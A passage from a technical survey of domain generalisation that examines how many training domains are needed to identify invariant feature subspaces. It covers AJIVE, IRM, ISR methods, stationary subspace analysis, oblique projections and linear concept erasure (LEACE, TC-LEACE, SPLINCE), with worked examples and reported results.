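The first term falls as one over the square root of the number of domains. The second stops falling once Eθ exceeds 1, and adding more domains leaves it at ρ²/θ. The next table shows both terms for θ = 0.5, without the factor containing m/(dθ), which is close to 1 when there are many features.

| Domains | First term, ρ = 0.01 | Second term, ρ = 0.01 | First term, ρ = 0.1 | Second term, ρ = 0.1 |
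| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2,500 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

With 1% relative noise, adding domains keeps helping into the thousands, but with 10%, most of the benefit comes from the first 25 or so. The omitted constants could change these thresholds considerably, but extra domains would still stop helping sooner when there is more noise.

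Yang and Ma prove that in the worst case no method can improve on the first term by more than a constant factor. In their simulations with weak noise, 20 features and between 25 and 10,000 domains, the error fell in proportion to 1/√E, which agrees with that term.

The second term comes from AJIVE's first step, which estimates each domain's signal space separately. Noise causes both random and systematic errors in these estimates, and averaging over domains cancels only the random ones. In simulations with stronger noise, the error leveled off when every domain had the same loadings (how much of each direction each sample contains).

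Yang and Ma do not rule out that a better method might avoid this floor, but they show that one strong alternative fails to. This estimator is given the true shared subspace and uses it to estimate each domain's own part. It then subtracts those parts and estimates the shared subspace again from what is left. In some cases, its error still stays above a constant times ρ⁴, no matter how many domains there are.

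According to *Spectral Joint Subspace Estimation for Heterogeneous Multi-View Data* (Li and Lyu, 2025), whether the floor matters depends on the signs of the loadings. If the signs are random and symmetric, the systematic errors differ from domain to domain and average out, so the total error again falls as 1/√E. If the signs align in most domains, a bias of order ρ² can remain. A spurious feature that correlates with the label in the same direction in most source domains, as coordinate 2 does in A and B, could cause this alignment. Adding more domains of the same kind would then not help much.

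For two domains, the method in *Bias-Corrected Subspace Intersection* (Song, Yang and Ma, 2026) removes most of the bias. Noise tilts a domain's weak directions out of its true signal space more than its strong ones, and this unevenness distorts the estimated intersection. The method rescales the estimated directions until all have about the same tilt, subtracts that common amount, and then finds the intersection. When the shared and domain-specific subspaces have similar dimensions, the second term shrinks from about ρ²/θ to about (ρ²/θ)√(m/d). With d = 128 features and m = 2 shared dimensions, it shrinks by a factor of 8.

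Song and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that no method can remove the remaining 1/θ term, so nearly aligned domains are hard for every method, not just AJIVE. The best possible error for more than two domains is still unknown.

The correction was tested on data from 40 mice, with 120 gene-expression measurements and 21 liver fatty acids for each. Earlier analyses suggest that genotype affects both data sets, while diet mainly affects the fatty acids. The new method's shared part was as closely associated with genotype as AJIVE's, and less closely associated with diet. This would be expected if less diet-specific variation leaked into the shared part, although the result comes from one small data set.

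The shared subspace can't be estimated reliably if the misalignment is too small compared with the noise. Yang and Ma show for two domains that when θ is much smaller than ρ, no method can tell one shared direction from two separate directions that nearly coincide. *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance matrices via a partially shared subspace* (2026) describes two ways the separation fails. A domain-specific direction with large variance may be so well aligned across data sets that it behaves like a shared one, or a shared direction may be too weak to stand out from the noise.

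### When the features are a nonlinear mixture

All of these results assume that the observed features are linear mixtures of the underlying ones. Without linearity, even noise-free data from one domain are not enough to identify the underlying features. According to *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026), we can recover the sources of a linear mixture if they are independent and non-Gaussian. Nonlinear mixtures require further conditions, usually either restrictions on the mixing function or enough variation between domains.

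Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, rely on variation between domains. In their basic model, a smooth, invertible function turns hidden variables z_s and z_c into the observed data. The distribution of z_s changes with the domain and that of z_c does not. They make three assumptions:

- The hidden variables have a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
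- Within each domain, all the hidden variables are independent of one another.
- The domains vary enough to affect each domain-specific variable separately. If these variables are Gaussian with fixed variances, for example, their means must not all move along one line when there are two of them. (This takes at least one more domain than there are domain-specific variables.)

If a learned model has its own variables, ẑ_s and ẑ_c, with the same structure, and exactly reproduces the data distribution in every domain, then the true z_s is a function of ẑ_s alone.

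To prove this, Li and colleagues write the true variables as functions of the learned ones and compare their log densities. They differentiate with respect to one of the learned invariant variables, then subtract the equation for one domain from the equations for the others. The terms that are the same in all domains cancel, leaving a set of linear equations for the derivatives of z_s with respect to ẑ_c. The third assumption makes zero the only solution, so z_s does not depend on ẑ_c.

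This guarantee covers only the domain-specific variables. The derivatives of z_c with respect to ẑ_s remain free, so the learned invariant variables may depend on both z_c and z_s. We need the guarantee for the invariant variables instead, because those are the ones the classifier is supposed to use.

The following example satisfies all three assumptions. Let z_c be two independent standard normal variables and z_s a single number. The learned model sets ẑ_s = z_s and rotates z_c by z_s radians to get ẑ_c. Rotation does not change the distribution of a standard normal pair, so ẑ_c has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of ẑ_s. Now let the label be the sign of the first number in z_c. A classifier trained on ẑ_c in a domain where z_s is close to 0 will almost always be right there, but it will almost always be wrong in a domain where z_s is close to π, because the rotation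 flips the sign of both numbers.

Li and colleagues' full model also uses labels and has four groups of variables instead of two. Even with these additions, the true variables that are both invariant and relevant to the label are a function of two learned groups, one invariant and one domain-specific. The classifier therefore receives both groups, along with the domain, so it still uses some domain-specific information.

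For the invariant variables that are unrelated to the label, they add a fourth assumption from earlier work, domain variability. It requires the probability of every set of hidden values to differ between at least two cases (combinations of domain and label), unless the set is defined by those invariant variables alone. This would rule out rotations like the one above, but it conflicts with independence. One counterexample is the set in which one of these invariant variables is above its median and a domain-specific variable is above zero, or both are below those thresholds. Because the two variables are independent and the median is the same in every case, this set always has probability one half. As written, the fourth assumption cannot hold together with the others, so no model meets the conditions of the guarantee that depends on it.

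*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) proves that both blocks are identifiable without requiring the individual hidden variables to be independent, but it also uses a domain-variability condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not satisfy their conditional independence assumption. In the three-coordinate example, coordinates 1 and 2 are independent only when we also condition on the label, as in the full model.

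Li and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two domain-specific variables (z_s) and two invariant ones, mixed by a neural network. With eight domains, target accuracy was 99.8%, and the learned domain-specific variables predicted the true ones with a root-mean-square error of 0.043. With only two domains, accuracy fell to 59.8% and the error rose to 0.127. This agrees with the theorem, which requires at least three domains in this setup. But the error measures only how well the model recovered z_s, and they did not test whether the learned invariant variables were free of z_s.

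## How many training domains are needed?

We can recognise a direction as domain-specific only if it behaves differently in at least two of the training domains. Suppose that in the photographs from the Thai eye clinics, lighting, camera wear and eye drops each shift the features along a different direction. One clinic has shifts of 2, 1 and 0 along these directions, and another has shifts of 1, 3 and 1. Twice the lighting shift plus the camera shift is 5 in both clinics, so this combination looks invariant even though it consists entirely of lighting and camera wear. A third clinic would probably have a different value, but some other combination of the three shifts would still be equal in all three clinics. We generally need four clinics to rule out every such combination.

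The number of domains needed depends on how many domain-specific dimensions there are, and on whether we compare best predictors, means or covariances.

### Comparing best predictors

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, count the domains in the Gaussian model that the three-coordinate example resembles. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. It determines m invariant features z_c and d_s spurious features z_e:

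z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e² I),

where N(a, C) is a Gaussian distribution with mean a and covariance C. Only μ_e and σ_e may change between domains. The mixture that the learner sees is linear in the main results. The learner has unlimited data from each of E domains, so any failure comes from having too few domains.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Among all such features, it selects those with the lowest average training loss.

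Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if E is at most d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, some features that meet this requirement include d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions. These features have a lower training loss than the invariant ones, so IRM selects them. They exist because a direction among the spurious features can have the same best log-odds weight in every training domain. For a unit direction p, that weight in domain e is 2p^T μ_e / σ_e². Making it equal in E domains imposes E linear conditions on the d_s entries of p, and these have a solution if E is at most d_s.

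The three-coordinate example has two spurious dimensions and two source domains, A and B. It departs slightly from the model because coordinates 2 and 3 have different variances in A. Let q be √7 times coordinate 2 plus coordinate 3.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of q | 5.29y | 2.65y |
| Variance of q given the label | 16 | 8 |
| Best log-odds weight on q | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Both the mean and the variance are twice as large in A as in B, so the best weight is the same in both domains. A classifier that uses coordinate 1 and q therefore meets IRM's requirement. It is 95.1% accurate in A and 91.5% in B, compared with 84.1% for coordinate 1 alone. In the new domain, its accuracy is 29% if coordinate 3 has unit noise.

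According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM recovers the invariant predictor with more than d_s domains, under mild conditions on the means and variances. But one of those conditions cannot hold with exactly d_s + 1 domains. Recovery fails, for example, if coordinate 3 is dropped, so that d_s = 1, and coordinate 2 has a within-class variance of 2.25 in A and 1.25 in B. The sum of coordinate 2 and half of coordinate 1 then has mean 2.5y and variance 2.5 in A, and mean 1.5y and variance 1.5 in B. The best log-odds weight on this sum is 2 in both domains, and the classifier is right 94.3% of the time in A and 89.0% in B. IRM would choose it over coordinate 1, even with two domains and only one spurious dimension. The safe number of domains is therefore d_s + 2, provided the means and variances follow no special pattern.

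Their simulation had three invariant features, which allowed 71.9% accuracy, and six spurious ones, which allowed 99.8%. They tested IRM on new domains in which the spurious means had the opposite sign. With up to six training domains, IRM usually did about as badly as plain training. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor. But IRM training was unstable and often ended at the same solution as plain training unless they tuned the penalty and the learning rate carefully.

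For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a predictor that passes the test without being invariant. It uses only the invariant features for inputs near the training domains' spurious means, and all the features everywhere else. Almost all the training data lie near those means, so the practical version of IRM, which penalises departures from the requirement, gives this predictor almost no penalty. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like a classifier trained in the ordinary way. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough there, its error can be about 97%. The proof shows only that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, not that training would find it.

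### Comparing class means

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same linear model but compute the subspace directly. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

1. In each domain, average the feature vectors of the examples with label +1.
2. Subtract the overall mean of these E averages, and apply PCA to the results.
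3. Remove the directions with positive eigenvalues and keep the rest.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the kept directions, using the data from all domains.

The invariant features contribute the same vector to every average, so step 2 cancels it and leaves only differences between spurious means. The resulting E vectors sum to zero, so they span at most E − 1 dimensions. Removing all d_s spurious dimensions therefore requires at least d_s + 1 domains.

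That number is enough if the mixing is linear and invertible and the spurious means are affinely independent (none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others). ISR-Mean needs no condition on the variances, so the counterexample to IRM does not affect it. It also avoids IRM's unstable training, because standard methods reliably find solutions for both PCA and the final linear classifier.

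With fewer domains, the estimated invariant subspace is too large. It contains every invariant direction, plus d_s + 1 − E directions along which the training domains' spurious means happen to be equal. The next table shows this for ten features, five invariant and five spurious.

| Domains | Directions removed | Directions kept | Spurious directions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
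| 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The problem would remain even if we knew that m = 5, because with two domains, nine directions have an eigenvalue of zero and the means provide no basis for choosing five of them. The 2022 version of step 3 keeps the m directions with the lowest eigenvalues, so here it chooses arbitrarily among the nine and may discard invariant directions. In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues recommend removing only the directions that vary noticeably across domains, as in the steps above.

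### Comparing class covariances

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, can work with just two domains. It subtracts one domain's covariance matrix for the examples with label +1 from the other's. The invariant features again cancel, which leaves

(σ_1² − σ_2²) SS^T,

where σ_1² and σ_2² are the spurious variances in the two domains and the matrix S describes how the spurious features enter the feature vector. The difference between two means is a single vector, but this difference is a matrix of rank d_s, so one pair of domains can reveal every spurious direction. ISR-Cov keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is zero.

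Wang and colleagues prove that this recovers the invariant subspace if the mixing is linear and invertible and the spurious variance differs between the two domains. ISR-Cov needs no condition on the means. But in the model, all the spurious features in a domain have the same variance, so if one variance changes, they all do. The three-coordinate example violates this strong assumption.

| | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
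| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistic for y = +1 in domain A | mean (1, 2, 0) | variances 1, 1, 9 |
| Statistic for y = +1 in domain B | mean (1, 1, 0) | variances 1, 1, 1 |
| Coordinate removed | 2 | 3 |
| Coordinates kept | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Accuracy of a linear discriminant in the new domain | 84.1% | 18.5% |

Each method removes one domain-specific direction and keeps the other. ISR-Mean keeps coordinate 3, which is harmless noise. ISR-Cov keeps the spurious coordinate 2, so its classifier is the same discriminant that failed earlier on all three coordinates. Removing both directions would leave only coordinate 1.

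More domains help only if they differ in new ways. Adding the new domain to the training data gives ISR-Mean a third class mean, (1, −2, 0), which lies on the line through the other two. The three means are therefore not affinely independent, and ISR-Mean still removes only coordinate 2. ISR-Cov would keep coordinate 2 however many domains we added, as long as that coordinate's variance within each class stayed at 1.

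With finite data, errors in the estimated covariances can hide a small difference between σ_1² and σ_2². Wang and colleagues therefore also run ISR-Cov on several pairs of domains and combine the resulting subspaces, in effect by averaging their projectors.

### Using more classes

Using all k classes in a task can reduce the number of domains needed. The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues introduces ISR-Multiclass, which runs the first steps of ISR-Mean on each class separately and combines the spurious directions it finds. Each class supplies up to E − 1 directions, so together they can cover the spurious subspace if k(E − 1) is at least d_s. The number of domains needed is d_s/k, rounded up, plus 1. For example, with five spurious dimensions and three classes, three domains can be enough instead of six.

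This saving requires the spurious means to change differently from class to class. If a new camera shifts every class by the same vector, ten classes reveal only one direction, just as a single class would. Wang and colleagues assume that the spurious means of all classes and domains together span the spurious subspace. This assumption still allows a shared shift, whereas a condition on the differences between domains would rule it out. In the two-class model, the means for y = −1 are the negatives of those for y = +1, so the second class adds no new directions.

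ISR-Regression adapts ISR-Mean to regression, where there are no classes. It compares the overall feature means across domains and again needs d_s + 1 domains. It also requires the invariant features to have the same mean in every domain. If their mean changed, the method would treat an invariant direction as spurious.

### Results on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues tested the two-class methods on synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious features, 2 to 10 domains, and 10,000 examples per domain. They shuffled the spurious features in the test data so that only the invariant ones could help. In the Gaussian tests, ISR-Mean needed six domains to match a classifier that was given the correct invariant features, as the theorem predicts. IRM and the other methods needed more domains.

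ISR-Cov matched that classifier with only two domains, on data that Wang and colleagues had changed so that the variances of the spurious features differed between domains. ISR-Cov needs these differences, and the original data had none. The multiclass method also needed roughly the predicted number of domains, for example three domains for three classes.

### Results on trained networks

The 2022 paper also applied both methods to features from trained networks (ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text), using three datasets in which an attribute misleadingly predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and negation words often accompany contradictions.

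A group is a combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. The table compares the networks' original final layers with the replacements from ISR. Reweighting gives rare groups more weight in training, and GroupDRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
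| Waterbirds, plain training | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA, plain training | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA, reweighting | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI, plain training | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI, reweighting | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
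| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The gains were large after plain training and small after GroupDRO, which already uses the attribute labels. ISR-Mean slightly lowered GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Average accuracy usually changed little, but ISR-Cov reduced it from 95.1% to 90.1% for the plainly trained network on CelebA.

ISR-Mean also helped with features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. On Waterbirds, an ordinary linear classifier on these features had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8% and ISR-Cov to 55.8%. With attribute labels for only 10% of the training images, ISR-Mean still had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% on the plainly trained ResNet-50.

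These results do not show that two domains are enough to find the invariant subspace of a real network. Each dataset has only two domains, one for each value of the attribute, so ISR-Mean can find only one spurious direction. Wang and colleagues assumed d_s = 1 for ISR-Mean and tuned d_s for ISR-Cov. They also shrank the features along the spurious directions instead of removing those directions completely.

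One direction may still be enough for this test. The difference between the average waterbird on water and the average waterbird on land should mostly reflect the background, which misleads the classifier. The test images come from the same two kinds of background, so worst-group accuracy measures how well a method handles a known attribute. It does not measure performance in a new domain that differs in some other way.

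A harder test of the multiclass method used images of ten digits. Each digit usually had its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. Applied to a network with ordinary training, the method raised average accuracy from 58.2% to 78.5% and worst-group accuracy from 0% to 21.9%. A network trained without the misleading colours averages 99.0%, so the method recovered about half of the lost average accuracy.

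### The number of epochs for stationary subspace analysis

The epochs of stationary subspace analysis play the role of domains. With d features and an m-dimensional stationary subspace, Király and colleagues prove that the subspace is unique if the number of epochs satisfies

E ≥ (d − m + 1)/2 + 1.

Each epoch after the first adds one equation for the mean and one for the variance. Each equation lowers the dimension of the set of false solutions by one, as long as the means and covariances have no special relationship beyond matching on the stationary subspace. With three features and one stationary direction, three epochs are enough.

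A and B are too few. All their feature means are zero, so only the variance equation is left. For a direction proportional to (v_1, v_2, v_3), it is

2v_1v_2 + 3v_2² + 8v_3² = 0.

Coordinate 1 satisfies this equation, but so does a cone of other directions. One is (3, −2, 0), the false solution from earlier, and another is (5, −2, 1), which has a variance of 1.3 in both domains after scaling to length 1. Adding the new domain as a third epoch leaves coordinate 1 as the only solution.

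Király and Larsen (2013), in *Fano Schemes of Generic Intersections and Machine Learning*, derive a sharper condition, which we can apply to covariances alone. Choosing an m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space involves m(d − m) free numbers. Requiring two covariance matrices to agree on that subspace imposes m(m + 1)/2 equations. With at least three epochs and covariances that are otherwise unrelated, the subspace is unique exactly when the equations outnumber the free numbers:

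E − 1 > 2(d − m)/(m + 1).

The result allows complex as well as real solutions, so fewer epochs are sometimes enough for real data. In the three-coordinate example, the formula gives four epochs, but three are enough because the remaining false solutions are complex.

A larger invariant subspace can need far fewer epochs, because two covariance matrices are less likely to agree by chance on every direction in it. With 128 features, the formula requires 129 epochs to identify a single stationary direction but only 10 to identify a 24-dimensional subspace, the size of DARSD's basis. The earlier bound by Király and colleagues gives 54 epochs for the 24-dimensional case, even though it also uses the means.

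An efficient algorithm can need many more epochs than it takes to determine the subspace uniquely. The basic algorithm of Király and colleagues needs d(d + 1)/2 − m(m + 1)/2 + 1 epochs, which is 7,957 for d = 128 features and a subspace of dimension m = 24. They outline a more complicated version whose requirement grows only in proportion to d.

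## What if the two parts are not orthogonal?

With enough domains, we can identify which directions change, but ordinary training does not make those directions orthogonal to the invariant ones. Many methods assume that they are. In *Manydg*, Yang, Westover and Sun (2023) treat each patient as a domain, estimate a patient direction for each feature vector, and subtract the orthogonal projection onto it. They justify this by observing that patient and label information lie in approximately different dimensions. If the directions are not quite orthogonal, the resulting error depends on which projection we use.

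### Three projections in a plane

Let a be the invariant direction and b the domain-specific one, both of length 1, so that

f = s a + t b.

We want the invariant coordinate s without any of t. Suppose the angle between a and b is 60°, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87). If s = 2 and t = 4, then f = (4, 3.46).

- Projecting onto a gives s + 0.5t = 4. Half of the domain-specific coordinate has leaked in.
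- Projecting onto the direction at right angles to b, which is (0.87, −0.5), gives 0.87s = 1.73. The domain-specific part is gone, but the signal has shrunk.
- An oblique projection moves f parallel to b until it meets the line through a. This amounts to dividing the previous result by 0.87, and it returns s = 2 exactly.

The oblique projection can also enlarge noise in f. According to a theorem in *Sampling and Reconstruction in Different Subspaces by Using Oblique Projections* (2013), the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector is 1 over the cosine of the angle between the subspace it projects onto and the complement of the one it removes. In the plane, this factor is 1 over the sine of the angle between a and b. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, which is why *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008) describes it as more stable under noise.

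The last row of the table assumes that s is the label, +1 or −1, and that f includes additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| Angle between a and b | 90° | 60° | 10° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of t that leaks when projecting onto a | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Share of s left after removing b orthogonally | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Noise factor of the oblique projection | 1 | 1.15 | 5.76 |
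| Accuracy after removing b, by either method | 97.7% | 95.8% | 63.6% |

The two ways of removing b give the same accuracy because they differ only in scale. The oblique projection restores the signal's size but not the signal-to-noise ratio. It also magnifies errors in the estimate of b. If that estimate is off by 1°, about 2% of t leaks into the result when the angle is 60°, and about 10% when the angle is 10°.

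Methods that look for the invariant directions and project onto them, such as AJIVE, can have the leakage shown in the first row. AJIVE can correctly identify a as the direction all domains share, but the coordinate along a still contains half of t. ISR-Mean and ManyDG estimate the changing directions and remove them, so they lose signal instead.

It is hard to say how far from orthogonal the two parts are in real networks. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, trained linear classifiers on a network's features for US patient records. The average cosine between the weights for predicting the diagnosis and those for predicting the domain was 0.05, an angle of about 87°. This is weaker evidence of orthogonality than it looks, since two random directions in 400 dimensions typically have a cosine of about that size. Classifier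 weights also depend on the noise, so they need not point along a and b. For example, if two coordinates have noise with unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, linear discriminants with perpendicular weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) correspond to class differences along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are only 37° apart.

### Orthogonal is not the same as independent

The angle between two directions doesn't determine whether the amounts of each in the data are independent. Coordinates 1 and 2 of the three-coordinate example are at right angles but correlated through the label. In the plane above, s and t may well be independent even though a and b are 60° apart. The ordinary perpendicular coordinates of f are then s + 0.5t and 0.87t, which have a correlation of 0.45 if s and t are independent and both have variance 1.

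Lazzaretto and colleagues require the subspaces to be both perpendicular and uncorrelated, which rules out splitting the plane with the 60° angle. When the variance of t changes, the principal directions rotate, so no fixed pair of perpendicular directions stays uncorrelated. Their method would have to keep the whole plane as one block, even though s never changes.

### Why only one of the two parts can be identified

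Adding a stationary signal to a non-stationary one leaves it non-stationary. Adding a non-stationary signal to a stationary one spoils it. Blythe (2011), in *Two Projection Pursuit Algorithms for Machine Learning under Non-Stationarity*, explains what follows for stationary subspace analysis, where the invariant part is the one with constant mean and covariance. For any number c, we can rewrite the feature vector as

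f = s (a + c b) + (t − c s) b.

The new domain-specific coordinate, t − cs, still changes, and s is unchanged, so this description fits the data as well as the original. With c = −0.5, our feature vector still has s = 2, but its domain-specific coordinate is 5 instead of 4. The invariant direction becomes a − 0.5b, which is at right angles to b.

So the data can determine s (up to scale) and the line through b, but not t or a. They cannot determine the angle between a and b unless we assume, for example, that s and t are uncorrelated. With more dimensions, the data identify the invariant sources up to a linear transformation, along with the subspace that the changing sources occupy.

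This is convenient for classification, because we only need the projection that cancels b. It is less convenient for someone who wants to study the changes, such as an engineer looking for faults in a machine. Standard algorithms take the directions perpendicular to the stationary projection, but *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis* (2011) points out that another projection may be more non-stationary. Finding that projection requires a separate search.

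### Whitening and weighted inner products

Whitening multiplies the features by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that the covariance becomes the identity. If s and t are uncorrelated and have variance 1, whitening also makes a and b perpendicular. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves this by taking A to be the matrix whose columns are the whitened directions. The covariance of the whitened features is then AA^T, which equals the identity, so A is orthogonal.

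When the parts are correlated, whitening can make orthogonal parts non-orthogonal. Coordinates 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 in domain B, and whitening that domain's features changes the angle between them from 90° to 120°. Stationary subspace analysis avoids this problem because c can take any value, including one that makes t − cs uncorrelated with s on average. The algorithms can therefore whiten first and then search only among orthogonal matrices, as *Geometry-aware stationary subspace analysis* (2016) describes.

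We can get the same effect without transforming the features by changing the inner product from u^T v to u^T M v. For the 60° example, the right weighting matrix M is

| | |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.58 |
| −0.58 | 1.67 |

With M, a^T M b = 0, and the weighted projection of f onto a has the correct coordinate, a^T M f = 4 − 0.58 × 3.46 = 2. M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of f when s and t are uncorrelated with variance 1.

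Hu and colleagues learn M during training in ExtraCare, their model for health records. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each feature vector v from a few active units, has weights W and gives a reconstruction v̂. They set M = W^T W and define the domain-specific part as

z = v − α v̂, with α = v^T M v̂ / (v̂^T M v̂),

apart from a small constant in the denominator. They then train a domain classifier on z.

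The remainder z is perpendicular to v̂ under any M, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the split is correct. The split is correct only if M makes the true invariant and domain-specific directions perpendicular, and the reconstruction loss does not enforce that. ExtraCare predicts from v itself, without subtracting z, so the projection affects predictions only through training.

The ablation suggests that weighting the inner product by M helps slightly. Hu and colleagues trained on intensive-care patients in the US Northeast and South and predicted diagnoses in the West and Midwest. ExtraCare's weighted F1 score was 68.6%, compared with 61.1% for training on the source data alone. With the ordinary inner product, the score was 67.6%, so M accounts for about one point of the 7.5-point improvement.

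### LEACE

Concept erasure removes the information that a classifier could use to predict some chosen attribute, such as gender, from a feature vector. If the attribute is the domain, it becomes a way of removing b. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive a formula for the linear case. Let x be a feature vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let z now be the attribute, coded as one 0-or-1 number per domain. Then

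r(x) = x − W^(−1) P W (x − μ), with W = Σ^(−1/2),

where P is the orthogonal projector onto the column space of W Σ_xz, and Σ_xz is the covariance between x and z. (If Σ is singular, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.) In words, LEACE whitens the features, picks out the part that correlates with the domain, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result.

After this step, all domains have the same mean feature vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal means are necessary and sufficient to prevent every linear classifier from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. LEACE changes the features less, in mean squared distance, than any other affine map that makes the means equal.

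The result is usually an oblique projection. In their example, x_1 and z are independent and each is +1 or −1, while x_2 = x_1 + z. Only x_2 reveals z. An orthogonal projection sets x_2 to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x_2 with x_1, the best guess at x_2 without z, for a mean squared change of 1. But as we saw in the plane, an oblique projection can lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of language models, the feature vectors in some layers grew without limit, and they had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection to stop the growth.

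The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erased attributes from the features that four networks computed for celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

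### Erasing the domain without erasing the label

Equalizing feature means is also the wrong goal in the three-coordinate example, because every feature already has mean zero in both A and B. LEACE therefore changes nothing and leaves coordinate 2 in place.

LEACE does worse if the label frequencies differ between domains. Suppose y is +1 in 50% of cases in A and 90% in B. The domain means are then (0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8, 0), and LEACE removes the direction (1, 1, 0). The only remaining information about the label is the difference between coordinates 1 and 2, which averages −y in A, 0 in B and 3y in the new domain. A classifier trained on this difference in A and B would mostly be wrong in the new domain.

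He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever a binary label and a binary attribute are associated. No linear score can then separate the labels while having equal means across the attribute both overall and within each label. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, drops the overall requirement and removes only the differences within each label. Fitting it requires both the label and the attribute, but applying it requires neither. In our example, it removes coordinate 2 whatever the label frequencies and leaves coordinate 1 for predicting the label.

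They tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which treats it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The table gives AUROC for features from a network trained on chest X-rays.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
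| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within the same diagnosis, better of linear and neural | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by about a quarter as much as LEACE did, while hiding the tube about equally well. Neither method hid the tube from a neural network. All the images came from one hospital, so the experiment tests erasure but not accuracy in a new domain.

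Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, protect the label in a different way. Their projection P must satisfy

P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy,

so it removes the covariance with the attribute and preserves the covariance with the label y. (They called the method SPLICE at first, and later papers call it SPLINCE.) This is possible unless the two covariances overlap, for example by pointing in the same direction.

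The protection makes little difference when a linear classifier is retrained afterwards. SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same directions and differ only in where they project what remains. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one, which is why the two ways of removing b in the plane gave equal accuracy. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC between the two methods. Like LEACE, SPLINCE equalises the overall means, so it cannot avoid the conflict with the label.

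It can matter when regularisation is used or when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model. Holstege and colleagues tried to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" by occupational stereotype while keeping factual cues, such as the word "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he".

| | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
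| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual cue | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual cue | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

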